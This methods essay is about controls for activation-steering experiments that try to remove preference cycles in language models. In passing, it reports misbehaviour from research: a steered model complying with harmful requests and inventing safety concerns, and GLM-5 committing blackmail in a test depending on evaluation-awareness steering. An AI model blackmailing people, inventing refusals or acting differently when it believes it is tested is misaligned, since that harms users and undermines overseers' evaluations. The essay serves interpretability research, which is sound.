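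Ties can also arise because the options never reach the model. Kirin's earlier tests cut long conversations off at 384 tokens, but the two replies came at the end. This made 615 of 8,000 pairs identical, and another 34 were already identical. A simple probe that compared the two texts gave all 649 pairs a score of exactly zero, which the scoring rule counted as wrong. This lowered its accuracy from 61.5% on the pairs that differed to 56.5% overall. A rule that counted zero as a win for the first reply would have marked all 649 pairs correct and raised the overall accuracy to about 64.6%.

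### Checks for answers that ignore the options

The most useful check is to show every pair in both orders and count how often the model picks the same option both times. A model that always picks the first option shown will never do this. A model with a strong, consistent preference will do it close to 100% of the time. A model that guesses will do it half the time by chance, so a share of 50% is no evidence that the options matter. For Kirin's evaluator the share was about 24%, lower than guessing would produce.

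If the choice probabilities are available, researchers can also measure the position effect directly. Suppose the content of the options contributes q to the margin of A over B, and being listed first contributes b. The margin is q + b when A comes first and q − b when B comes first. The average of the two margins is q, and half their difference is b. With only one order, researchers can't separate q from b.

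Researchers should average the margins rather than the probabilities. Suppose A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, and being listed first adds 3 to an option's score. A beats B 98% of the time when listed first and 12% when listed second, an average of 55%. The averages for B over C and A over C are 55% and 63%. Converting these averages back into margins gives a cyclic sum of about −0.13, even though the model has a single evaluator and a constant position bias. Averaging the margins directly gives a sum of exactly zero. Cai and colleagues make this point more generally.

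Researchers can also show the model two copies of the same option. Only position or label can then decide the answer, so any preference beyond chance measures that bias. With 100 such prompts, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Another check replaces one option with a meaningless string of words, which a model that reads the options should reject in either position. But a model may pass this check and still let position decide between two sensible options.

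An average across pairs is not enough, because a few choices can affect many triads. Suppose an altered model picks the same option in both orders for 41 of 45 pairs, or 91%. The other four pairs can belong to as many as 32 of the 120 triads. They are also likely to be the pairs with the closest options, where cycles are most common. Position could therefore account for the loss of every cycle even though the model passes the test on 91% of pairs.

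Opposite position biases can also cancel out in an average. Zhang, Meng and colleagues call DeepSeek-V4-Flash effectively position-invariant because its estimated average bias was close to zero. Yet in 106 comparisons it chose the same position in both orders, the first position in 38 and the second in 68. Researchers should therefore report the position effect separately for the triads that were cyclic before the intervention.

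The explanation becomes implausible if the altered model picks the same option in both orders for nearly all of the pairs in those triads, and if its ranking stays the same when the list is reshuffled and given new random labels. Ties and refusals should also be no more common than before. A model that picks the longer answer would pass all of these tests, because its choices do depend on the options.

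## Could the intervention be acting on something other than its target?

An altered model may answer every question, read every option and follow no crude rule, yet have lost its cycles through an off-target effect, one unrelated to the evaluator the researchers targeted. This is a serious risk because researchers name a direction after the examples they used to find it, and those examples usually differ in several ways at once.

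Suppose researchers want a direction for honesty. They average a model's activations over some honest answers, do the same for some dishonest ones, and subtract the second average from the first. If the honest answers also sound less sure of themselves and turn down more requests, the result is roughly

v = a × honesty + b × hesitancy + c × refusal + …

The vector v is a weighted sum of the directions for several properties, and each weight is how much the two sets of answers differ in that property. Subtracting v while the model runs therefore makes the model less honest, but also more confident and more willing to accept dubious requests.

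Now suppose the model has to choose between writing tasks.

| Task | Interest | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A scene in which a character makes a poison | 3 | 2 |
| A history of poisons | 2 | 1 |
| A shopping list | 1 | 0 |

The model picks the more interesting task unless the risks differ by more than 1, in which case it picks the safer one. So it picks the scene over the history, the history over the list, and the list over the scene. This is the threshold rule for products, with risk in place of price. Subtracting v makes the model less cautious, so it now picks the scene over the list, which removes the cycle. Researchers who rely on the vector's name will conclude that they suppressed an honesty evaluator, although honesty never affected these choices.

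In this example the model did weigh two considerations. If the change in confidence had removed the cycles, the researchers could also be wrong about the number of evaluators, because a more decisive model with one evaluator produces fewer cyclic triads in single rounds. A change of tone could make the model follow a simple rule, such as favouring warmly worded options. A change of topic towards money, for example, could make price outweigh everything else.

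### Directions with several effects

The name "value" can be misleading. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed, which is what "value" means in reinforcement learning. They generated 300 conversations in which an assistant had to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash", from feedback of +1 or −1. To find this direction, they took the first paragraph the assistant wrote after discovering the rule, and subtracted the average activations before the text satisfied the rule from the average after it did.

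Steering towards high value made the model more likely to say that a partial solution to a mathematics problem would turn out correct. It also made the model backtrack less and write shorter code with fewer comments. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. When the researchers asked whether the solution was incorrect, steering towards high value made "yes" less likely, so the vector wasn't simply promoting that word.

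The axis is somewhat connected to preferences. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick one word from lists. After training, the preferred word had the highest value on the axis in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. But steering along the axis on an option's words in the prompt didn't make the model pick that option more often. Jiang and colleagues interpret the axis as the model's confidence in its own course, not as the desirability of an option.

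If altering this axis makes cycles disappear, a change in confidence would explain the result better than the loss of a value evaluator. The change in confidence could act as a change of gain, or it could shorten the model's deliberation. Xu and colleagues found that asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason step by step raised its rate of non-transitive preferences, so a vector that makes the model reconsider less might lower the rate in some models.

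The "preference vector" mentioned near the start is a stronger candidate for an evaluator, because it does control choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues describe it in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000, used the choices to fit a score to each task, and trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations at the end of the user's message. The predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 on new tasks and at 0.83 on topics left out of the training. A probe trained on a separate model's representation of the text did worse, which suggests that the vector reflects more than the content of the tasks.

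Steering along this vector also changed behaviour unrelated to choosing between two tasks. Adding it at 5% of the typical size of the activations raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Subtracting it cut compliance with benign requests from 100% to 70%, and the model invented safety concerns. Asked to rate its willingness to do a task from 1 to 10, the model gave answers ranging from 0 at one extreme of steering to 12 at the other. The vector also separated true statements from false ones by about 1.9 standard deviations.

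One test showed that the effect of the intervention depends on where it is applied as well as on its direction. The researchers wrote business prompts that contained an ethical problem, such as a tip about a secret acquisition, and matching prompts that had a routine detail in its place. Subtracting the vector at the words of the routine detail made the model report ethical problems in 49% of cases, although there were none. The rate was 2% when they subtracted it at a neutral passage elsewhere in the same prompt.

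Gilg and colleagues attribute all these effects to one evaluative representation, which tracks how favourable something is to the model. That is plausible, since a model that views a harmful task more favourably should be more willing to do it. Refusals stayed near their usual level when the researchers steered pairwise choices, so refusal doesn't explain those results. But in an experiment on cycles, a vector with these effects could restore transitivity either by changing how the model ranks the options or by lifting a veto on one of them, and the choices alone wouldn't show which.

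Sometimes an intervention works almost entirely through a side effect. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) examined vectors that change how a model describes its own appetite for risk. The experimenters identified twelve "shortcut" directions, which reflect general habits of responding. When they ablated these directions from the model's activations during the test, steering almost stopped working, and the median effect fell to −0.11 times the original. When they ablated twelve random directions instead, it was 0.99 times the original. The risk vectors had apparently been changing the answers through processes that have no special connection with risk.

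A named contrast can also include more than one relevant factor. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector built from 270 pairs of prompts that contrast an automated grader with a human one. Steering towards the automated grader made the model behave worse in two test scenarios but slightly better in a third. A reader commenting on the post proposes that such vectors share a component for the presence of any grader, and that the rest distinguishes humans from machines.

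Side effects measured in one setting may not appear in another. Adding the preference vector made Gemma's answers more evil when a prompt gave it an "evil" persona, but under the default assistant persona, ratings of evilness stayed at the bottom of the scale at every strength. Side effects can also depend on training. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering a model towards one behaviour brought out a second behaviour only after fine-tuning had linked the two. Each condition had only ten questions, but the result is a reason not to assume that side effects found in one model will occur in another.

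### Controlling choices without being needed for them

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices in 150 pairs of tasks, showing each pair in both orders. At the strongest setting, the steering vector was 6% of the typical size of the activations. Gemma's chance of choosing a given task was about 1% when they subtracted the vector on that task's words and about 99% when they added it. They settled on 6% after seeing the results, so the range of strengths is exploratory, but the effect is too large for that to matter much.

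They then removed the vector by projecting it out of the activations at every token, and asked the model for its choices again. Between 98% and 99% of the choices stayed the same, even when they removed it at the layer where steering worked best. If the vector were the model's evaluator, removing it should have changed many more. Removing a random direction had a larger effect, leaving 75% to 97% of the choices the same.

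The researchers give two readings. The one they consider simpler is that the model spreads the computation of a choice over many directions, so it can still compute the choice without this one, while a random removal may disturb several that it is using. The weaker reading is that losing any one of 5,376 directions is too small a change to matter. They say that ruling this out would require removing several directions together.

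A further result supports the first reading. After removing the vector, they trained a new probe on what remained, removed that direction too, and repeated the process. The new probes still predicted scores for familiar kinds of task almost as well, although they failed on new topics. So plenty of information about preferences remained after the removals. The second reading is hard to reconcile with the results for random directions, because those removals took out just as few dimensions and some of them changed a quarter of the choices.

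Another possibility is that Gemma's activations normally have only a small component along the preference vector. Projection deletes only the activity present along a direction, so removing this component would change little, while steering pushes it far beyond its usual range. The random directions matched the preference vector in number and length, but not necessarily in how much activity their removal deleted, and the matter is unsettled. The steering result shows that later layers respond to the vector, but not that they depend on it in ordinary use.

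The two kinds of removal would affect cycles very differently. Suppose each choice has the same independent chance of being reversed. A cyclic triad remains cyclic only if none or all three of its choices are reversed.

| Direction removed | Choices unchanged | Original cycles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | 98–99% | 3–6% |
| Random direction | 75–97% | 9–56% |

Removing a meaningless direction could make many cyclic triads transitive just by changing choices at random. If a model has ten options and 10 cyclic triads, reversing a quarter of its choices at random would break about 6 of the original cycles and create about 21 new ones. A researcher who followed only the original cyclic triads would see more than half of them become transitive and miss the new cycles, so the researcher needs to recount every triad after the intervention.

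*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) suggests another way steering could work without acting on a representation of value. In five models, steering controlled whether the model called an external tool, although the activations at those steps were not consistently aligned with the steering vector. The paper suggests that the format concentrates the whole decision in a single token, so intervening there is enough. Pairwise tests concentrate the decision in the same way, because the answer is often just "A" or "B".

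Another experiment by Gilg and colleagues shows that such a point can carry information that affects the model's choice. They ran a prompt with its two tasks in reverse order, then copied the activations at the token that ends the user's message into a run with the original order, a technique called activation patching. This flipped the model's choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. When they patched one layer at a time, the choice flipped in more than half of cases between layers 28 and 34, and hardly ever before layer 25 or from layer 35 on.

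They then varied the receiving prompt in a smaller sample.

| Receiving prompt | Choices flipped |
|---|---|
| Same two tasks | 84% |
| Same tasks, relabelled from A and B to 1 and 2 | 75% |
| Two unrelated tasks | 31% |

When neither of the original tasks was among the options, the pasted activations could still direct the model to a position. The researchers therefore attribute 31 points to a signal for "whatever is in this slot" and the other 53 to a signal for a particular task, though they call the evidence tentative. If they are right, an intervention at this token may change the positional signal rather than the evaluation of tasks. The previous section showed how a positional preference can remove cycles when the order of the options is fixed.

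The vector was also not specific to one ranking. Gemma's preferences under the evil persona had a slightly negative correlation with its default preferences (−0.15), but the vector learned from the default preferences predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of 0.24. Across six personas, steering moved the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95% on average. So one direction can predict and steer choices under several conflicting rankings, and an intervention along it doesn't target any particular one.

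Accurate prediction also doesn't guarantee effective steering. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted preferences even better than in Gemma, with a correlation of 0.946 against 0.874 at the layers the researchers compared. Yet steering moved choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. With much stronger steering, the shift stayed between 5 and 17 points, with no clear trend. This was a pilot with ten pairs. The researchers mention that Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, and this may weaken steering along a single direction.

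The Qwen result affects how to interpret steering experiments on cycles, whether or not the cycles disappear. If steering along an accurate probe's direction leaves them in place, that is poor evidence against an evaluator, because the intervention may not have affected it. If the cycles disappear, the probe's accuracy is no reason to attribute the change to the property it predicts.

### When unrelated vectors work just as well

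Tests of misbehaviour give reason to doubt that a vector's name describes what it does. Developers worry that models behave well only because they recognise a test, so they steer against "evaluation awareness" and see whether behaviour gets worse. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of doing this with Claude Opus 4.6. Inhibiting one evaluation-awareness vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while the other vectors and random controls had substantially smaller effects.

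In 2026 the Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail. The team built vectors aimed at evaluation awareness, as well as control vectors from pairs of sentences with no apparent connection to it. One pair differed only in whether a woman placed a book on the top or bottom shelf.

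The book vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector aimed at evaluation awareness. Its effect depended on the direction of steering, so it was not just adding noise. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf often led the model to say that it was in a test and then refrain from blackmail.

The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal a real effect of evaluation awareness, but wants more work before anyone relies on them. The two findings concern different models and controls, so they don't directly contradict each other. A random direction may have little overlap with the directions a model uses, whereas the difference between two real sentences is more likely to coincide with some of them. "Top" and "bottom" also have figurative meanings, so the contrast may be more meaningful than it looks.

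Suppose researchers subtract an honesty vector and a model's cycles disappear, but subtracting an unrelated vector of the same size, such as one for shelves, also removes them. Honesty then doesn't explain the result. The cycles were evidently easy to disturb, and the researchers have learned more about that than about what caused them. If they had tried only the honesty vector, the intervention would have looked successful.

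Even random directions are not always neutral. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-3.1-32B towards or away from social events (changes in the relations between characters) as it wrote 100 stories per condition at each of six strengths. They compared these stories with unsteered ones and with stories steered along one fixed random direction.

At the second-highest strength, steering raised the share of social events by 17.1 percentage points in one direction and lowered it by 24.4 in the other. At the highest strength, the changes were 26.1 and 32.7 points. But the random direction also lowered the share at both strengths. The intended effects were still clear when Jung and colleagues compared them with the random direction, so this changes the size of their result but doesn't overturn it. For example, if the random direction lowered the share by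 5 points (an invented figure), the effects relative to it would be 22.1 points up and 19.4 down, instead of 17.1 up and 24.4 down.

Steering also changed the shares of the two other kinds of event, changes within a character and changes in the story's world. Some of this is expected, because some events belong to more than one kind. In Gemma-4-31B, whose activations predicted upcoming events best of the four models tested, steering in either direction reduced social events at higher strengths, and many stories degenerated. If a researcher had steered Gemma only in the direction meant to reduce social events, the intervention could have looked successful.

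The same can happen with transitivity. If adding an honesty vector and subtracting it both remove the cycles, honesty is unlikely to be the reason, because increasing and decreasing it shouldn't have the same effect. Honesty could still be the reason if the vector shifts the balance between two evaluators, since a large enough shift either way would leave only one of them determining the model's choices. But the two directions should then produce different rankings, as they did in the example with two evaluators.

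### What to measure alongside transitivity

Researchers often check for side effects with tests of reasoning or truthfulness. The broader benchmark in *SteeringControl*, by Siu, Crispino and colleagues, evaluates steering aimed at bias, harmful generation and hallucination, and also measures effects on secondary behaviours such as sycophancy and commonsense morality. In pairwise choices, a more sycophantic model might consistently pick whatever the questioner seems to want, and a change in moral judgment could reorder any options with moral implications.

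For an experiment on cycles, the most useful measurements are those that correspond to a way of losing them.

| Measure before and after | If it changes, the cycles may have gone because |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence, backtracking and length of reasoning | the model became more decisive or deliberated less |
| Refusals of harmful and harmless requests | a veto on certain options weakened or strengthened |
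| Tone and subject of free writing | the model now favours a style or a topic |
| Agreement with the user's stated opinion | the model is choosing what it thinks the user wants |
| Answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions | the vector promotes a particular answer |
| Strength of preferences on unrelated subjects | the gain changed for all choices |

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the check to yes-or-no questions. The experiment tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could notice concepts injected into its activations. A vector that merely made the model say "yes" more often, or made it less sure of its "no", would have produced false successes. So the experimenter injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and the rate of "yes" didn't rise.

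The test should include prompts that the intervention ought not to affect. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) tests each vector on 120 prompts where the target behaviour is at stake and 100 where it isn't, and measures perplexity on both. A good vector affects only the first group. A test for cycles could likewise include choices to which the supposed evaluator is irrelevant. If an honesty vector also makes a model's choices between holiday destinations more consistent, it is probably not acting through honesty.

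The model's self-reports are a weak substitute for these tests. In the study of risk-taking, the directions that changed the model's behaviour were largely separate from those that changed its self-reports. Removing the self-report directions preserved 92% to 97% of two vectors' effects on behaviour. An intervention could therefore change how a model chooses without changing the values it describes, or the reverse.

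If nothing in the table changes, researchers can rule out large side effects of those kinds, on those prompts and at that strength. Small side effects are still possible, and they could matter because a cycle may depend on a single choice. If none of 100 requests leads to a new refusal, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Researchers also can't rule out changes in behaviour they didn't measure, or a change confined to the comparison itself. Deleting the y coordinate of the circular comparator would leave confidence, refusals and tone unchanged, even though that model never contained an evaluator that the deletion could remove.

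Conversely, side effects don't refute the claim that the intervention silenced an evaluator, because a real evaluator might influence refusals and confidence, as the preference vector seems to. Researchers can test whether the side effect alone is enough to remove the cycles. They can make the intact model equally incautious another way, such as with an instruction, and see whether the cycles disappear. They can also repeat the original intervention while holding the refusal directions at their usual values. If the cycles return, the intervention was working through refusal.

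## Which control interventions separate the explanations?

Checks for side effects detect only the changes that researchers think to measure. A control intervention can detect others because it matches the real intervention in some respect but lacks the feature researchers think matters.

### A zero vector

The simplest control is to run the whole experiment with a vector of zeros. The prompts, code and counting stay the same, but nothing changes inside the model. If the model answers deterministically, the results should match the intact model's exactly, and any difference points to a software fault.

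If the answers are sampled, this control also measures how many cycles disappear by chance. Suppose researchers test many separate triads on a model with the weak single evaluator described earlier, which makes about 24% of them cyclic in a single round. If they add the zero vector and retest only the cyclic triads, about 24% of those are cyclic again, so about 76% of the cycles disappear even though the model has not changed. If they retest every triad instead, about 24% are cyclic both times.

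### Random directions of equal size

Adding random vectors of the same length as the intervention vector tests whether any change of that size would remove the cycles. Researchers need several random vectors because one can't show how much the effects of random directions vary. Jung and colleagues used one random vector, which lowered the share of social events in stories by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths.

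Some steering vectors fail even this comparison. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays and compared each vector with 20 random ones. In one model, CheXOne, all three chosen vectors changed the accuracy score by an amount within or near the range of the random vectors.

The real direction often beats random ones easily, though, because random directions are nearly perpendicular to it. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with any given direction, positive or negative. For the 2,560 dimensions of Qwen3-4B, that is 0.02, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the same value. A random vector therefore barely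 affects whatever the real vector acts on.

In an experiment on cycles, it is even easier for a vector to outperform random directions, because random disturbance usually adds cycles. A vector that only made the model more decisive could remove more cycles than nearly every random direction without suppressing an evaluator.

### Random directions with an equal effect on unrelated outputs

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and barely to others. Researchers can match the disturbance instead of the length. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the intact model gives each possible next word a probability p and the altered model gives it q, then

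KL = Σ p ln(p/q).

The KL divergence is zero if the intact and altered models give identical probabilities. If the intact model gives two words 50% each and the altered model gives them 71% and 29%, the divergence is about 0.10.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain why equal length is not an equal dose. For small interventions,

KL ≈ ½c²s,

where c is the vector's length and s is how sensitive the model's outputs are to that direction. Suppose s is 0.2 for an honesty vector and 0.002 for a random one. At length 1, the honesty vector produces a KL divergence of 0.1 and the random vector only 0.001. The random vector has to be ten times longer to disturb the model equally.

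Researchers should measure this on prompts unrelated to the choices under study, so that the matching doesn't depend on the effect they want to test. Raj used 48 prompts about other behaviours and accepted a random direction as a control if its KL divergence was within 10% of the real vector's. These matched controls had almost no effect on the target behaviours.

Intervening along a random direction, matched for how much it disrupts the model, tests for general damage. If disruption alone removes the cycles, the random direction should often remove them too. However, the match holds only for the prompts researchers used, and an intervention could disturb pairwise comparisons far more than it disturbs ordinary text.

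A random-direction control is a poor test for a change of gain, since few random directions are likely to make a model more decisive. Researchers can test for a change of gain without another intervention by multiplying all the intact model's log-odds margins by one number, chosen so that their average size matches the altered model's, and then simulating single answers. If the simulated choices lose as many cycles as the real ones did, a uniform change of gain is enough to explain the loss.

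### Directions rebuilt from shuffled labels

Random directions also lack the structure of a vector built from real sentences. Raj also used a stricter control, which randomly swaps the labels within the answer pairs used to build the real vector. This keeps the examples and method the same but removes any consistent link to the label.

Luo and colleagues compared this control with two easier ones, using a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. The controls were 320 random directions, 320 random combinations of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most, and 320 directions from shuffled labels. All 960 produced a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on unrelated prompts.

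Across 128 questions, the real vector raised the average score for the intended answer by 4.23. The p-values below are adjusted for testing against three families.

| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Did as well as the real vector | Adjusted p | Cosine of 0.5 or more with the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Random within the main activation directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 8% |
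| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25% |

The researchers had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance. By that standard, the vector passed against the first two families and narrowly failed against the third. They also required the vector to do well on the questions where it worked worst. The seventh-smallest of the 128 changes was −1.5, which was not convincingly better than the controls in any family.

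The overall result was therefore negative, which Luo and colleagues describe as a failure to establish that the vector was specific. They don't treat it as evidence that the vector was nonspecific, because they don't know how often the worst-case test would detect a specific one. Reversing the vector moved the score by −3.90, so the effect did depend on direction.

The random directions were almost perpendicular to the real vector (last column of the table), and their cosines with it had a standard deviation of only 0.014. The cosines for the shuffled-label directions had a standard deviation of 0.577, the same as for numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The four shuffled-label directions that beat the real vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so they may have worked because they were largely the same vector.

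This overlap comes from how the control is built. If the two answers differed in exactly the same way in every pair, flipping some of the differences and averaging would give a scaled copy of that difference, possibly reversed. Adjusting it to an equal dose would then produce the real vector or its exact opposite. In practice, the differences are only partly alike across pairs, so the shuffled vectors partly overlap with the real one.

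Adding more pairs doesn't solve the problem, because averaging shrinks the overlapping part and the rest together, and the rescaling undoes the shrinkage. Reversing exactly half of the pairs helps, because it cancels whatever is equal in all of them. Luo and colleagues did this in a later experiment, reversing eight pairs in every sixteen.

Controls that overlapped only modestly with the real vector still had a large effect. When the researchers grouped all 960 controls by their cosine with the real vector, those near 0 had on average 29% of its effect, compared with 73% for cosines around 0.3, 85% around 0.5 and 97% around 0.9. These averages pool three families of controls in one layer of one model, so other vectors may behave differently. The real vector had a clearly larger effect than every random direction, but many other directions worked nearly as well.

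Adding a vector and subtracting it can both remove cycles, as the example with two evaluators showed, so a control that points the opposite way from the real vector might match its effect. This can't happen with sycophancy, because a vector that points the wrong way makes the model more sycophantic. About half of the shuffled directions would have a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 with the real vector, and any of these might share its effect on cycles. Researchers should therefore report each control's cosine next to its effect on cycles, and look separately at the controls with little overlap.

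Outperforming a vector built from shuffled labels also doesn't show which property of the examples matters. In the examples used to build the sycophancy vector, the positive answer always began with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the first word as thoroughly as their link to sycophancy.

A further experiment suggests that this kind of confusion happens. Luo and colleagues tested two models on 64 facts, with a user who was either wrong or right, and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, the vector raised the score for correcting users who were wrong. In three of them it also lowered the score when the user was right, so the vector may have made the models contradict users whether or not they were right.

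### Directions for unrelated concepts

A vector built from a consistent but irrelevant contrast tests whether any meaningful direction would have the same effect. One such control, a book-and-shelf vector, changed GLM-5's rate of blackmail.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show how much another control can add to a random one. They gave models worked examples of a task with the answers mixed up, then steered them with a vector taken from correct examples. On their scale, an effect of 1 means steering helped as much as copying in the activations from a correct prompt at every remaining layer.

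In a Llama model translating English into Spanish, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.82, and no other vector of the same size exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model putting verbs into the past tense, a vector from a different task had an effect of at least 0.61, compared with 0.54 for the task's own vector. A random vector had an effect of only 0.18, so using it as the only control would have made the task's own vector look fairly specific.

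Researchers can also keep the vector fixed and change the answer labels. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about whether a behaviour was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given situation, then reassigned the letters. For example, with "expected" moved to A, "taboo" to B and "normal" to C, steering from "taboo" towards "expected" should have favoured A over B if the vectors tracked meaning. The vectors mostly followed the old letters instead, with an average push of 3.00 in log-odds towards those letters and −0.33 towards the intended meanings.

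These figures already exclude the average effect of random vectors of equal size, so the random control had not revealed the problem. The part of the vectors that mainly controls the choice of letter made up 15% of their squared length but accounted for 96% of the effect. The result varied with the task. On another dataset about social norms, the vectors mostly followed the meaning. Researchers who study cycles can build a vector with one set of labels and test it with another. If the new ranking changes when the labels do, the vector was acting on the labels.

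### Ablating components of similar importance

The control for an ablation is to remove something else that matters about as much. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) compares altering selected neurons in a model that judges hazards with altering the same number of random neurons, with altering neurons from the same layers, and with altering neurons of similar average activity. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches the amount of activation removed instead of the number of parts. It adds features of the activations to the control in random order until ablating them would remove as much activation as the real ablation.

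Control components can match the target components in number and activity but still differ in importance. Li and Subramani found that ablating one task's larger components often hurt other tasks almost as much, so a good control would use components known to matter for something. Researchers can choose them by their KL divergence on unrelated prompts, as with steering. If the target is the most important component in its layer, they may have to match it with a group of smaller ones.

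Researchers should also check that the control affects the model. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), ablating a direction cut the number of answers showing a behaviour called derailing from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, but it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 answers. Because the random ablation affected the model, it is informative that derailing barely changed. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, by contrast, removing random directions changed more of Gemma's choices than removing the preference vector did.

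### A permutation test for cycles

To compare the real intervention with its controls, researchers need one number for each. A suitable one is the fall in the number of cycles per complete triad. If 12 of 120 triads were cyclic before the intervention and 2 are afterwards, the rate has fallen from 10% to 1.7%, or by 8.3 percentage points. Researchers calculate the same fall for every control, and then

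p = (1 + number of controls that do at least as well) / (1 + number of controls).

If 30 of 100 controls reduce the rate by at least 8.3 points, p is (30 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.31. Both counts include the real intervention because, if it were no different from the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. It would then finish in the top 31 about 31% of the time. Controls that tie with the real intervention raise p, which matters when several interventions remove every cycle.

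The number of controls limits how small p can be. With 20 controls, p can't go below 1/21, or 0.048, even if none of them removes any cycles. Luo and colleagues began with 100 controls in each of three families. After the adjustment for three families, the smallest possible p was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no result could meet their threshold of 0.01 until they used more controls.

The test also requires researchers to choose the real intervention and the controls in the same way. Suppose they try ten unrelated vectors with no special effect and report the one that removes the most cycles. Each vector has a 5% chance of reaching p = 0.05, so at least one will do so about 40% of the time. A fair control would repeat the whole search 100 times, each time drawing ten random vectors and keeping the best. The same applies to a search over layers or strengths.

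### Why 120 triads are not 120 observations

Ten options form 120 triads but only 45 comparisons, so each comparison belongs to eight triads. Changing a single answer can therefore create or remove up to eight cycles.

Suppose a model ranks ten options perfectly from A to J, except that it picks J over A. Each of the eight options in between then forms a cycle with A and J. An intervention that reverses this one answer removes all eight cycles. If researchers treat the 120 triads as independent and compare the cycle counts before and after, Fisher's exact test gives p of about 0.007, although only one answer has changed.

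This problem is easy to overlook because it doesn't arise when a model guesses. If each comparison is a coin flip, knowing that one triad is cyclic doesn't change the chance that another is, even if the two share a comparison. The dependence appears when a model mostly follows a ranking, as in the example.

The comparisons are not fully independent either, because each option appears in nine of them. If the model misreads one option, all nine may change. Gao and colleagues had a similar problem with questions about the same setting and behaviour, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole groups of questions.

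For cycles, researchers can resample the options by drawing ten at random from the original ten, allowing repeats. They count the cycles in each sample before and after the intervention. An option drawn twice counts twice, but triads containing two copies of the same option are left out. They repeat this several thousand times and use the middle 95% of the changes in the count as the margin of error. In the example, 59% of the samples are missing A or J and therefore have no cycles for the intervention to remove, so the margin of error includes zero.

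The comparison with control interventions doesn't need this correction, because the real intervention and the controls are all tested on the same triads. But it only shows whether the intervention was unusual for those ten options. Resampling gives some idea of whether the result would hold for other options, but ten is a small number for that. Testing several separate sets of options would show this more reliably.

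### Positive controls

A failed test is weak evidence unless the method can pass when it should, so Luo and colleagues also tested a vector that makes a model continue English text in French. That vector passed in both models. A vector for making text less toxic passed in one model but not the other. None of these passes held under a stricter analysis that allowed small departures from the test's assumptions.

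They also planted directions with known alignment to the behaviour. A planted direction beat all three families of controls when its alignment was 0.20, but not when it was 0.15, which is about the alignment of the real sycophancy vector. The comparison with all three families could therefore miss a direction as well aligned as the sycophancy vector. An alignment of about 0.07 was enough to beat the controls when they were only random directions.

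The ideal positive control for cycles is a model in which researchers have installed two evaluators. They can do this by adding two small networks to the model, training each on its own ranking, and using a switch to pick one of them for each choice. This is safer than just training a model on choices from two conflicting rankings, because that model might learn a single comparator that produces the same win rates. With the scores and the 60/40 split from the two-evaluator example, the two-network model has a majority cycle, and turning off either network leaves the other's ranking.

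The experiment also needs a model with only one installed evaluator. Researchers can add a circular comparator to it and adjust the two parts until the model's choice probabilities match those of the two-evaluator model. Then they give models of both kinds to colleagues who don't know which is which. Suppose the colleagues report two evaluators in 18 of 20 models that have two, and in 3 of 20 that have one. A report of two evaluators is then six times as likely for a model that has two as for a model that has one, so it should raise the probability that a model has two from 50% to about 86%. Evaluators that arise in ordinary training may be harder to isolate than installed ones, so the figure for real models could be lower.

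No published experiment appears to have done this with evaluators, but Shih and colleagues did something similar with another kind of internal state. They trained language models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's internal representation of this bit without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% when the researchers edited random directions.

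Because the researchers had designed the rule, they knew what should follow from a real change of state. They could also see when an intervention produced the right answer by some means other than changing the state. An ordinary steering vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time in one version, but only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that represented the state.

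### What each control can rule out

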